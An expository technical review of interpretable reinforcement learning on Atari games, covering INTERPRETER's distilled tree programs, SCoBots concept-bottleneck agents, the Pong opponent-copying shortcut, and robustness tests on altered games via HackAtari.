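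In Seaquest, where masking leaves 54 of the 172 original features, the total number of features including differences falls from 14,878 to 1,485. INTERPRETER collects up to 100,000 states, so at four bytes per number the full table would take up to about six gigabytes before tree fitting starts, and the masked table about 0.6. When INTERPRETER ran out of memory, Kohler and colleagues recorded the score of random play, so part of the improvement they report from masking comes from avoiding these failures. Their results do not show how much masking improves a tree that would have fitted into memory anyway. In Tennis, masking has no effect because all 16 features change during play.

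INTERPRETER then runs VIPER's cycle of play, labelling and refitting ten times, with 10,000 new states each time, and keeps the tree that plays best. It limits the number of leaves instead of the depth, so the tree can use most of its tests on the part of the game that needs them. A tree with K leaves has 2K − 1 nodes, so what Kohler and colleagues call a 64-node tree has 32 leaves and 31 tests.

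The last step translates the tree into a Python program, turning each test into an if-else statement. INTERPRETER also merges branches that lead to the same action. For example, if one side of a test leads to "do nothing", and a second test on the other side can also lead to "do nothing", the program needs only one statement with two conditions.

### What the differences contribute

Kohler and colleagues tested INTERPRETER on versions of eight Atari games that sometimes repeat the last action instead of carrying out the new one. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their oracles on six of the eight. For Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes were enough to beat the oracle. A program can match a mediocre oracle without playing well.

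They then repeated the experiment without the differences. No axis-parallel tree came close to its oracle, even with many nodes. Both kinds of tree had the same information, since the differences can be computed from the coordinates. Only the tests a single node could make had changed, and this determined whether a small tree could play.

The staircase from the earlier Pong example explains why. With 31 leaves, it compares the heights of ball and paddle correctly for about 97 per cent of all combinations, but this one comparison takes up almost all of the program's 64 nodes. A tree that takes coordinate differences as inputs makes the comparison in one node and can use the rest for other things.

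The result probably applies only to small trees, because VIPER's axis-parallel trees for Atari Pong came close to perfect play once they were large enough. But they needed 31 nodes just to reach an average score of 0, whereas Kohler and colleagues show a Pong program with only seven branches that scores 15.5. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different inputs, oracles and game settings, but the gap is large.

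The differences may also have made VIPER's weighting of states less useful. On Atari Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that trees with the weighting played about as well as trees of the same size without it, while Bastani and colleagues had found a large advantage. Kohler and colleagues offer three possible explanations, one of which is that their trees make oblique tests. That would make sense if the weighting mainly helps trees with too few leaves to get everything right.

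Good features were not enough for INTERPRETER to match its oracle on Tennis. Kohler and colleagues describe the scores on the two games where it did not match the oracle as comparable, but they also say that no program for Tennis reached the oracle's level, even with 64 nodes. The player in Tennis moves in two directions and can play above or below the net, and the oracle's strategy differs between the two sides. When Kohler and colleagues fitted one 32-node program for each side and chose between them with a single test on the player's height minus the opponent's, the combination beat a single 64-node program. The single program already had this height difference as a feature. However, CART chooses each split by how well it immediately separates the actions, and splitting on the side of the net probably helps little until later splits build on it. Kohler and colleagues list this greedy behaviour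 as a limitation.

INTERPRETER's extra features are also limited to differences between two numbers. Kohler and colleagues suggest adding combinations of more than two features, other weights, and functions such as sines. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, went further in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples instead of by acting. They also start from the observation that a decision tree depends heavily on its input features, and they have a language model write new features for the tree as code.

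### Reading the programs

The table gives the printed Pong program in full. Positions are normalised, not in pixels, and vertical positions count from the top of the screen. The player's paddle is on the right, and "gap" is its vertical position minus the ball's.

| Gap | Ball's horizontal position | Further condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most −0.59 | at most −0.61 | none | up |
| at most −0.59 | above −0.61 | gap at most −0.81 | down |
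| at most −0.59 | above −0.61 | gap above −0.81 | stay |
| above −0.59 | at most 0.05 | opponent's vertical position at most 0.25 | down |
| above −0.59 | at most 0.05 | opponent's vertical position above 0.25 | up |
| above −0.59 | above 0.05 | gap above −0.43, and ball's horizontal minus vertical position above −0.20 | up |
| above −0.59 | above 0.05 | any other case | stay |

Most of this program makes sense. When the ball is on the player's side, the paddle moves down if it is well above the ball, moves up if it is too low, and otherwise stays. But it stays when the difference between their heights is from −0.81 to −0.43, and a reader would expect this range to be centred on zero. If the normalisation shifts or scales the two heights differently, the difference is not a distance on the screen, and the reader needs the normalisation constants to convert it to one. One condition also subtracts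 the ball's vertical position from its horizontal position, which has no obvious meaning.

Kohler and colleagues say that the differences remain easy to understand because they represent, for example, a distance along one axis. This is true of the best ones, but INTERPRETER forms every possible difference, and CART does not favor the meaningful ones. The Seaquest program printed in the paper contains twelve differences, and three of them mix a horizontal with a vertical coordinate, such as a shark's vertical position minus a submarine's previous horizontal position. Each coordinate is clear on its own, but a reader learns very little from their difference.

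Pairwise differences can also make a program harder to read when the original features were already the right ones. In a farming simulator, Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. INTERPRETER's program chose the same action as the expert every time, but it tests quantities such as nitrogen minus days since planting and nitrogen minus biomass. A tree that tests only the number of days since planting would need six tests, and a farmer could read it.

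In the paper's user study, 19 machine-learning practitioners compared INTERPRETER's Pong policy with those of three other methods and rated it highest for explainability, interpretability and trust. The questionnaire told them they did not have to read the policies carefully, only to understand how each one works. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how readable the format looks than of whether people could find a mistake in a policy. The questionnaire also described the object positions as what the agent observes, so nobody rated the code that produces them.

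### Editing a program

The main benefit of a readable program is that a person can correct it. According to its manual, the aim of Seaquest is to rescue divers. But the game rewards the agent for destroying enemies and not for bringing divers to the surface, so neither the oracle nor the distilled program learned to rescue them. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of a 32-node program to move the submarine up whenever `diver_0.x > 0`. Without retraining, this edit raised the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

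They edited the Pong program in the same way, replacing the opponent's height with the ball's to remove a shortcut. Making either correction to a neural network would normally require changing the reward or the inputs and retraining it.

The Seaquest rule is easy to change but harder to read than it looks. Kohler and colleagues explain it as a rule about divers the submarine has already picked up. Someone who took `diver_0` for a diver still in the sea would expect the submarine to rise whenever a diver appeared, leaving the diver behind. The rule's meaning depends on how the extractor assigns names to objects and what value it uses when an object is absent, and neither is in the program.

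An editor also can't write a rule about something the extractor leaves out. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent playing Seaquest can't learn to use the oxygen bar if its level is not in the state. By the same logic, a person can't add a rule that sends the submarine up for air when oxygen runs low. Kohler and colleagues say it is difficult to identify which features a task requires.

### Evaluation and pruning since 2024

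Two later papers build on this method, and neither tests trees on pixels. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to measure a policy's interpretability without expensive user studies. Their Atari trees also took inputs from OCAtari. Some of the distilled policies solved Pong, which has 20 input numbers in this benchmark, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. The number of inputs also predicted the interpretability scores better than any other property of the task. Object coordinates give a program far fewer inputs than 28,224 pixels, but a game with many objects can still have more coordinates than a small program can handle.

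In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled neural policies into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned them. Their most successful method removes the nodes that the policy visits least often, and undoes a removal if the reward drops too far. For a simulated lunar lander, it shrank the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. All the tasks were classic control problems or simulated robots, whose inputs are physical quantities like angles and velocities, and none were Atari games.

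Pruning can remove tests or merge leaves, but it cannot add a feature, so it cannot replace a series of tests on single features with one test on the difference between two. Ringer and Tokic follow INTERPRETER's distillation step, but they describe fitting an ordinary tree to the oracle's states and actions and do not mention pairwise differences. This may be why their 1,024-leaf tree for the running robot HalfCheetah earned only 5,023 against the oracle's 8,898, although Kohler and colleagues had reported matching their own oracle on the same robot in 2024. Differences between the two oracles could also explain the discrepancy.

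Ringer and Tokic measure a tree's readability by its number of leaves, but they acknowledge that what the nodes contain might also matter a great deal. They note that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its attributes are clear.

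## Concept bottleneck agents and the Pong shortcut

INTERPRETER computes every difference between two coordinates, and CART selects the useful ones. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) instead had a person choose which relations between objects a policy may use. They call their agents SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. One of the resulting trees led them to discover that their Pong agent was steering by its opponent's paddle, which, as far as they knew, nobody had noticed. This is a shortcut, meaning that the agent relies on a feature that predicts success in training but is not what the task is about.

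### From the screen to an action

A SCoBot's object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, with each object's class, current and previous position, height and width, most common colour and, for some objects, orientation. A fixed set of functions then computes relational concepts from this list, such as the vertical distance between ball and paddle. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units takes these concepts as input and learns from the game's reward which actions to choose. Finally, VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which plays the game.

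The object list and the list of relations are both concept bottlenecks. Most earlier concept bottleneck models were image classifiers whose concepts described single objects, such as their colour or shape. Delfosse and colleagues argue that games also need concepts for the relations between objects.

In their experiments, OCAtari supplied the object list, so the scores, like INTERPRETER's, assume nearly perfect positions.

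The table lists the functions, and its last column shows the games for which Delfosse and colleagues kept each one. For each game, they removed the functions they considered unimportant.

| Function | What it computes | Games that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per axis | horizontal and vertical distance between two objects | all except Seaquest |
| Euclidean distance | straight-line distance between two objects | none |
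| Trajectory | where one object lies along another's line of travel | Tennis |
| Centre | midpoint between two objects | Skiing |
| Speed | pixels moved per step, as one number | Freeway, Tennis |
| Velocity | movement per step in each direction | Pong, Skiing, Kangaroo, Asterix |
| Colour name | the nearest named colour, such as red | none |
| Closest objects | limits the list to the objects nearest the player | Bowling, Freeway, Skiing, Kangaroo |

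Suppose the ball in Pong has moved from (36, 60) to (40, 62) and the player's paddle is at (140, 75). The functions then give a horizontal distance of 100, a vertical distance of 13 and a ball velocity of (4, 2). A tree can test any of these numbers in one node. A designer can also give the tree the objects' own properties unchanged, so that it can test the paddle's vertical position on its own.

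Delfosse and colleagues justify the last stage with a 2022 result by Çağlar Aytekin, who showed that neural networks of the kind they use are equivalent to decision trees. This equivalence is of little practical help because each unit switches on or off based on a weighted sum of all its inputs. The equivalent tree therefore has oblique splits, and with 128 units it could in principle need up to 2^128 leaves. VIPER's tree is a much smaller approximation that may act differently from the network. An early version of the paper used a rule-extraction method instead of VIPER, and Kohler and colleagues describe that version of SCoBots.

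### What a person supplies

A person must first supply the functions. Distance and speed are sensible defaults for most games, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose others. INTERPRETER avoids this step, but it uses differences that mean nothing to a reader.

A person can then prune the inputs by removing a property such as colour, a whole function, a function for one particular pair of objects, or an action that does nothing in the game. In Pong, a user might drop the score displays from the object list and stop computing the distance between the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues expect pruning to leave the network with fewer irrelevant numbers to learn from and the reader with fewer irrelevant tests to work through in the tree.

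Pruning also shortens training, because the program computes the concepts one after another on an ordinary processor. Training an agent on Kangaroo took 21 hours and 21 minutes without pruning and 6 hours and 1 minute with it. Across nine games, training took an average of about 7.6 hours for pruned agents, 10.8 for pixel-based agents and 12.5 for unpruned SCoBots.

The third contribution is extra reward computed from the concepts. Since every concept is a number with a known meaning, a person can write a formula R = Σ α_g · g, where g runs over the concepts and each weight α_g sets how strongly the agent should seek or avoid a high value of g. For example, a negative weight on the distance between ball and paddle would encourage the agent to stay level with the ball.

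Delfosse and colleagues use the name "guided SCoBots" for agents with pruned inputs and, in some games, extra rewards. They acted as the human expert themselves, so their results show what people who built the system and studied the games could do with it. An outside expert may achieve less.

### Scores on nine games

The experiment covered nine Atari games. Agents trained for 20 million frames with each of three random seeds, and the environment repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. The pixel agents used for comparison had a convolutional network and the same learning algorithm, PPO. Each score in the table averages 60 test episodes. The human scores come from earlier work.

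| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Pixel agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
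| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as pixel agents on every game and slightly better on five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. The unguided scores support this, apart from a tiny deficit on Freeway. But the guided agent scored about 21 points lower than the pixel agent on Boxing. Boxing was the only game in which the pruning removed the objects' previous positions, which left the agent unable to tell how its opponent was moving. That may explain the lower score, and would mean that the experts pruned something the agent needed. The guided Tennis agent scored 0.0 with no variation, so it seems more likely to have avoided playing than to have played evenly.

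In some games, the pixel agents in the table are a weak baseline. The same team's pixel agents scored 13,297 on Kangaroo and 10,433 on Asterix under the settings of an older version of the environment, which does not repeat actions at random. Those agents also trained with limits on the size of rewards, while the agents in the table trained without them. Several things changed at once, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but "on par with pixel agents" is a weaker claim when the pixel agents have learned so little.

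The scores in the table are probably the trees', since the conference version of the paper uses SCoBots for the tree and NN-SCoBots for the neural network behind it. The table's caption does not confirm this.

### Removing the relations

Delfosse and colleagues then removed the relational concepts and gave their agents only the objects' own properties. This made a significant difference for the neural networks on one of the nine games, Seaquest, while the tree policies got worse on six.

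A network can recover the missing relations. A single unit that gives the paddle's height a weight of +1 and the ball's height a weight of −1 computes the difference between them, and training can find such weights without anyone specifying them. An axis-parallel tree has to approximate that difference with the long staircase of comparisons described earlier. Because a large tree can do this, Delfosse and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that decision trees cannot recompute relations, though they concede that a tree may encode some relations implicitly.

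INTERPRETER's similar experiment compared trees only with other trees. This experiment also tested neural networks, which played well without relations on eight games, so the trees usually still had a good oracle to imitate. The networks had presumably worked out the relations internally, but distillation passed on only their actions, not the relations.

Seaquest does not fit this account neatly. According to the paper's list of pruned inputs, the guided Seaquest agent used no relational functions, yet it scored more than twice as much as the unguided agent, which had all of them. The guided agent would have had none to remove, so the Seaquest result presumably comes from an agent with different inputs.

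Losing relations also makes the agent harder for an expert to correct. An expert can easily delete "distance between the paddles" from a list, but cannot easily delete the same comparison when it is spread over dozens of tests on single heights. The expert also cannot build a reward from a distance that the agent's program never computes.

### An agent that followed its opponent

Pong's built-in opponent moves its paddle to the height of the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which equals 100 per cent when one quantity is an exact linear function of the other, was 99.6 per cent. It may be somewhat lower when a trained agent plays, because each point the agent scores is a ball the opponent failed to reach.

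An agent can therefore earn nearly the same reward by matching the opponent's height as by matching the ball's. If the agent's paddle is at height 100, counted from the top of the screen, and the ball and the opponent are both at 60, either rule moves the paddle up. The rules conflict only when the opponent stops tracking the ball. If the opponent stays at 60 while the ball comes in at 150, the agent should move down, but one that copies its opponent moves up and loses the point.

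Delfosse and colleagues found this when they read the tree of an unguided Pong agent. For one game state, they printed the part of the tree that led to the action "up". Of its six conditions, four concern the vertical distance between ball and paddle, one concerns the paddle's own height, and one checks whether the vertical distance between the two paddles is greater than 8. On a poster about the work, they summarize the decision by saying that the player moves up because its vertical distance to the enemy is positive. In the paper, they infer that the agent is "largely ignoring the ball's position".

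The printed conditions do not show how much the agent relies on the opponent's height. The ball appears in four of them and the opponent in one, but reliance on a test depends on how many states reach it and how often its result changes the action, and a single path through the tree shows neither. The path does show that the opponent's height affects the choice of action, which is odd enough to make a reader suspicious.

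Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, making the paddle a more reliable signal. This would make sense for an agent that sees pixels. It is less convincing for SCoBots, which got their positions from OCAtari, because OCAtari reads the game's memory and can follow objects even when they aren't drawn. The high correlation between the paddle's and the ball's positions is enough to explain the shortcut without the flicker.

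### The hidden-enemy test

To check their suspicion, Delfosse and colleagues made a version of Pong called NoEnemy, in which the opponent is invisible but still returns the ball. They tested agents trained on the normal game in this version without further training. SCoBots and pixel agents both fell to the level of random play, which loses a game by 20.7 points on average. Pixel agents trained with DQN instead of PPO also collapsed.

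Hiding the opponent would hardly affect a person who knows Pong, since a player only needs to see the ball to return it. The result is therefore strong evidence that the agents depend on seeing the opponent. It is weaker evidence that they ignore the ball, because hiding an object also gives the agents inputs they have never seen. If the program fills in a zero for the missing opponent's vertical position, the vertical distance between the paddles equals the position of the agent's own paddle, which ranges from 34 to 190. A test for whether this distance is greater than 8 would then succeed in every state, and one such test near the root could ruin a tree that otherwise used the ball sensibly. Pixel agents face a similar problem, since they have never seen a screen with one paddle.

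The conference version adds a test that mostly avoids this objection. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, until the player hits it back. Every object is on the screen at a normal height, but the opponent no longer follows the ball just when the agent needs to know where the ball is. Delfosse and colleagues cite LazyEnemy alongside NoEnemy as evidence of the shortcut, and Kohler and colleagues write that many policies fail on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) later included both changes in a much larger collection of altered Atari games.

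### What the tree added to an importance map

Researchers often explain pixel agents with importance maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. Delfosse and colleagues' maps for their PPO and DQN agents highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. This looks like a sensible way to play Pong, since a person might also watch all three, using the ball to decide where to stand and the opponent to decide where to aim.

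The importance maps correctly marked the opponent as important, but a highlighted paddle is compatible both with aiming away from the opponent, which is good play, and with copying the opponent, which is the shortcut. The tree distinguishes the two because it tests the vertical distance between the paddles, and its leaf gives the resulting movement. This is the strongest argument that readable inputs made the discovery possible. A soft decision tree on pixels, with a heat map at each node, would have left much the same ambiguity as the importance maps.

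The tree still supplied only a hypothesis, which helped the testers choose which of many possible changes to the game to try. Most of the evidence came from the altered games, and testers can alter a game without a readable policy. In CoinRun, a platform game whose training levels always have a coin at the far end, researchers moved the coin and found that neural agents still ran to the end of the level. Hiding Pong's opponent would have caused the same collapse in a pixel agent.

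Distillation adds a further complication, because a tree's own decisions can be read exactly from its tests, but its oracle's cannot. As long as the ball and the opponent move together, a test on either one splits the training states in almost the same way, and small accidents in the data can decide which one CART uses. A network that follows the ball could therefore yield a tree that follows the opponent, or the reverse. VIPER's extra rounds of play do not help, since the opponent tracks the ball in those games too. Even a tree that matched its oracle perfectly in ordinary games might choose its actions for a different reason. To find out, researchers have to run both the network and the tree on games that break the link, such as NoEnemy and LazyEnemy.

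### Removing the shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the agent by deleting the opponent from the object list and training again. The new agent could not compare the paddles because it no longer had the opponent's height. It scored 17.5 on normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for the agent with the shortcut, and it also played well when the opponent was invisible. They attribute its success to steep shots that the opponent has trouble catching, which it can play without information about where the opponent is.

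Deleting the opponent from the inputs removes the shortcut, but it also removes legitimate uses of that information, such as aiming at the empty part of the opponent's side. This does not measurably hurt performance against Pong's simple built-in player, but it might against a better one. SCoBots also allow a more selective repair, which deletes only the distance between the paddles. This might not be enough if the opponent's vertical position remained an input, because the network could work out the distance itself, as the experiment without relations suggests, and the tree could approximate it.

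An extra reward can also keep agents from using the shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues rewarded an agent for keeping its paddle close to the height of the ball, and they observed that such agents did not rely on the opponent. They had originally added this reward because an agent playing at random needs about 2,230 steps on average to win its first point. With the extra reward, a starting agent produced a winning shot about every 820 steps. The printed formula for this reward is the distance itself, which would reward the agent for staying away from the ball, so a minus sign is presumably missing.

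Editing INTERPRETER's Pong program was quicker because it needed no retraining. After a change to only one of its six tests, the program played the normal game as well as before, and its performance no longer dropped on LazyEnemy. Such an edit is possible only when the program is small enough for a person to find every place where the opponent matters.

Tree size may be a problem for SCoBots, since VIPER's trees can grow too large to grasp as a whole. Delfosse and colleagues mention shallower trees as future work. In Kohler and colleagues' user study, practitioners rated SCoBots below INTERPRETER, whose closest rival was a method that expresses policies as logical rules. The decision path in Pong was readable enough to arouse suspicion, but it didn't show how much the agent used the ball.

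### Kangaroo and Skiing

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor and free her young from monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and fight. One printed path of the unguided tree tests the horizontal distance to a monkey and ends in a punch. This agent interprets the game correctly, but the score it maximises does not match the game's stated purpose.

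Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the young kangaroo. The guided agent then completed the level every time, unlike the unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents. The paper describes this reward as based on the distance between mother and young, but the printed code encodes the route through the level. It checks which floor the mother is on, rewards moving left on some floors and right on others, and adds a smaller reward for moving up.

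Skiing is difficult because the agent loses points for time at every step, but the most important reward, for the pairs of flags it skied through, comes only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent for staying close to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. When they added a reward for speed, it skied down the slope. They write that the guided agent reaches human scores. Its score of −6,530 covers about 83 per cent of the distance from random play to the human score. The unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents did worse than random play.

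The first Skiing reward used only readable quantities but still produced behaviour that its writers had not foreseen. They noticed because they watched the agent, which was plainly standing still between two flags. They might have missed a subtler flaw.

### Who has to know what to remove

None of these corrections came from the tree alone. Someone had to know that a Pong player should follow the ball, and someone had to study the opponent's movements to understand why copying them worked. Almost everybody knows to follow the ball in Pong, but in a less familiar task, a rule such as "stay level with the other player" might look like a good strategy, and a reader would have no reason to object to it. The early version of the paper acknowledges this dependence by assuming that the user has adequate knowledge and good intentions. The paper also warns that a malicious user could apply the same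 tools to steer an agent towards harmful behaviour.

Even knowledgeable people make mistakes when choosing inputs. The guided Boxing agent may be one example, and the description of Pong's controls may be another. The paper's text calls "left" and "right" equivalent to doing nothing, but its pruned action list keeps both and drops "up" and "down".

VIPER's Pong tree used a state whose features were chosen by hand before training. That state left out the opponent's paddle, so the tree could not have taken this shortcut, and its designers could not have discovered it by reading the tree. Delfosse and colleagues found it because they started with a list that included objects a good player can do without. Pruning early can block a shortcut, but a designer who wants to learn what an agent relies on has reason to start with the longer list and prune later.

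The list of objects limits all of this work. OCAtari leaves out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, and Delfosse and colleagues cite that game as one their concepts do not cover. A test on the distance to a ghost would be easy to read but often misleading, since a ghost ten pixels away may be behind a wall and far away by any open path. Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding a path-finding algorithm, which could supply the length of the shortest open route as a new concept. The tree would still have a single readable test, but a reader would also have to trust the program that mapped and searched the maze.

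## Whether object inputs remove shortcuts: altered Atari games

Deleting the opponent from the object list removed one Pong agent's shortcut, but someone had to know about the shortcut first. An agent with object inputs may have other shortcuts that nobody has looked for, and finding them requires games in which the usual regularities fail. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a collection of such games. Its software overwrites bytes in the console's memory while an Atari game runs, a technique that Delfosse and colleagues had made possible with OCAtari. The changes can turn a paddle red, stop the cars in Freeway or keep the monkeys out of Kangaroo, while the rest of the game works as before.

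### Pixel agents and people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a 2025 preprint, uses these games to test whether agents can cope with an easier version of a task. Most of its changes simplify a game or only recolour it. Six kinds of pixel-based agent, including DQN and PPO, trained only on the original games and then played both the original and altered versions. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, over 30 episodes and three random seeds.

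The PPO agent's score dropped on 14 of the 15 altered games that human players also tried. In a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, it fell from 13,525 to 0. The exception was Bowling with only two pins, where its score rose from 67 to 80, but random play scored 90. In LazyEnemy, a version of Pong whose opponent stands still after returning the ball, the PPO agent's score fell from 18 to −15. Another pixel agent, trained with IMPALA (an algorithm that gathers experience from many games at once), fell only from 9 to 6.

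The human players did better on the altered version than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. The researchers recruited 160 people online and kept the results of 128, an average of eight or nine per game. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Average scores rose from 460 to 2,431 in Kangaroo and from 2,626 to 12,192 in Seaquest without enemies.

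Some of this gain may be practice, since people always played the altered game second and, unlike the agents, could keep learning during the test. The people also weren't especially good, and in Pong they improved from −15.2 to −12.2, barely better than the failing PPO agent. Still, their scores make it unlikely that the agents collapsed because the games had become harder. People also got worse in two games, Bank Heist, in which police cars replaced two of the banks, and Ms. Pac-Man, which had a different maze.

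### Six kinds of object input

An appendix to the preprint repeats the test with agents that receive objects instead of raw screens. Four of the six inputs come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025). Its method, OCCAM, draws a box around each object and hides everything outside the boxes. The table describes what each input keeps of a Pong screen.

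| Input | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Object masks | the ball and paddles as they normally look, on an empty background |
| Binary masks | a white box for each object |
| Class masks | a box for each object, with one shade per category |
| Planes | a separate black-and-white image for each category of object |
| Object vector | a list of numbers, such as the objects' positions in the last two frames |
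| SCoBots | relational concepts and object properties, as described above |

The first four inputs remain images, so a convolutional network can process them. Blüml and colleagues suggest that ordinary object detectors could supply the boxes, but they took the boxes from OCAtari in their experiments. These agents therefore had nearly perfect object positions, as did the tree programs discussed earlier.

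The next table gives scores from the preprint's appendix. Each cell shows the score on the original game and then on the altered one, and the pixel column is the PPO baseline. The first four changes affect how the game looks, and the last five affect how it behaves or where things are.

| Game and change | Pixels | Binary masks | Planes | Object vector | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player turned red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
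| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 | 7,990 → 8,042 | 2,175 → 2,175 | 2,230 → 2,230 |
| Amidar, enemies become pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 525 → 513 | 527 → 108 | 357 → 25 | 116 → 18 |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
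| Boxing, fighters swap places | 99 → 57 | 96 → −65 | 97 → 37 | 87 → −35 | 51 → 63 |
| Frostbite, ice floes rearranged | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 732 → 0 | 2,013 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 293 → 0 |

### Changes of appearance

New colours ruined the pixel agent's play in Boxing, Breakout and River Raid, but hardly affected the agents in the other columns. The object-vector agent chooses its actions from extracted features alone, so if the extractor returns the same features for the recoloured screen as for the original, the agent takes the same action, whether its policy is a network or a tree. Object masks, which keep each object's colours, protected the agent less. The mask agent's score in Breakout fell from 216 to 99 when the paddle and ball were red.

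Whether object inputs protect a tree from a colour change depends on the extractor. OCAtari's memory reader takes the ball's position from bytes in the game's memory, so the ball's colour doesn't matter. VEM, OCAtari's image-based extractor, searches for fixed colours and would probably fail to detect a ball that had turned red. A tree that uses VEM's output would then get a wrong position because of a change that a person would barely notice.

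In Amidar, where pigs replace the usual enemies, the extractor's output probably does change. Planes and object vectors sort objects by category, so if the extractor puts pigs in a new category, the plane or the numbers that the agent learned to use stay empty. A tree that tests an enemy's position would have the same problem. Binary masks have no categories, and the agent that used them played almost as well as before. The evidence for the object vector is mixed. In Blüml and colleagues' own test of the same change, the average score of the agent that used it rose from 199 to 322, but results varied widely.

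### Changes of behaviour

On LazyEnemy, the object vector did even worse than raw pixels. The vector leaves out the background, the score and the colours, but it still contains the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, which rise and fall together in normal play. An object list keeps any misleading correlation between the objects on it.

Correlations of this kind can also arise without an opponent. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross several lanes of traffic, and the cars always move during training. When the cars were stopped, the agents with binary masks or the object vector scored 0, while people's scores doubled from 17.7 to 35.8. Perhaps the agents had learned to wait for a car to pass, which never happens when the cars are stopped. In Boxing, an agent might learn which way to punch from its usual side of the ring instead of from the opponent's position. When the fighters swapped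 places, the agent with binary masks scored −65, far below the pixel agent's 57, so object inputs can make this kind of failure worse.

The zeros in Seaquest probably have a different cause. The agents had learned to score by destroying enemies, which is impossible once the enemies are removed. People found other ways to score. Every agent also scored 0 in Kangaroo without dangers, although the object-vector and SCoBots agents had already scored 0 in the original game. If an agent learned the wrong goal from its reward, better inputs alone won't correct it.

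SCoBots kept or improved their scores in Pong, Freeway and the swapped Boxing match. Relational concepts may have helped, since the distance between two boxers means the same thing on either side of the ring. But we would also expect a Pong score of 17 from an agent whose designers had already removed the opponent from its inputs, and the appendix labels these agents only "ScoBots", without listing their concepts. An unpruned SCoBot's performance had collapsed when its opponent became invisible. The Pong result may therefore reflect a person's knowledge of the shortcut more than any general benefit of relations. In several games the SCoBots also started from low scores, such as 51 in Boxing, where unguided SCoBots scored 97 in the paper that introduced them.

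### Masks as a remedy for the Pong shortcut

Blüml and colleagues tested their masks on the two altered versions of Pong that had exposed the shortcut. Every agent in the table scored the maximum of 21 on the normal game. They did not report the pixel agent's score when the opponent was hidden.

| Input | LazyEnemy | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | −4.4 | – |
| Object masks | 20.0 | 21.0 |
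| Binary masks | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Class masks | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| Planes | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| Object vector | −21.0 | −20.9 |

Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent can avoid the shortcut without a symbolic description of the screen, contrary to the SCoBots paper's claim. They credit the convolutional network, which combines nearby parts of an image first. The ball bounces off the agent's paddle, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen, so the network can more easily connect the paddle's movement with the ball. In a vector, the heights of the ball and the opponent are two numbers, and neither is placed closer to the agent's paddle.

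This can't be the whole explanation, because the pixel agent also has a convolutional network and still lost. Masking must contribute something, perhaps by removing clutter that makes a small ball hard to pick out. The benefit is also less consistent than it looks from the averages. For binary masks on LazyEnemy, the 95 per cent interval runs from −2 to 20, which could mean that the agent learned the shortcut in only some of the three training runs.

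The preprint reused some of these agents and confirms the large gap between masks and the object vector, but it ranks the masks differently, with object masks scoring 12 and planes 17. Blüml and colleagues turned off random action repeats during testing, which may explain part of the difference. Results for pixel agents vary just as much. An agent trained with C51, a variant of DQN, scored 18 on LazyEnemy in Blüml and colleagues' tests and −13 in the preprint. Whether an agent fails an altered game evidently depends on the particular trained model and the test settings as well as on its inputs.

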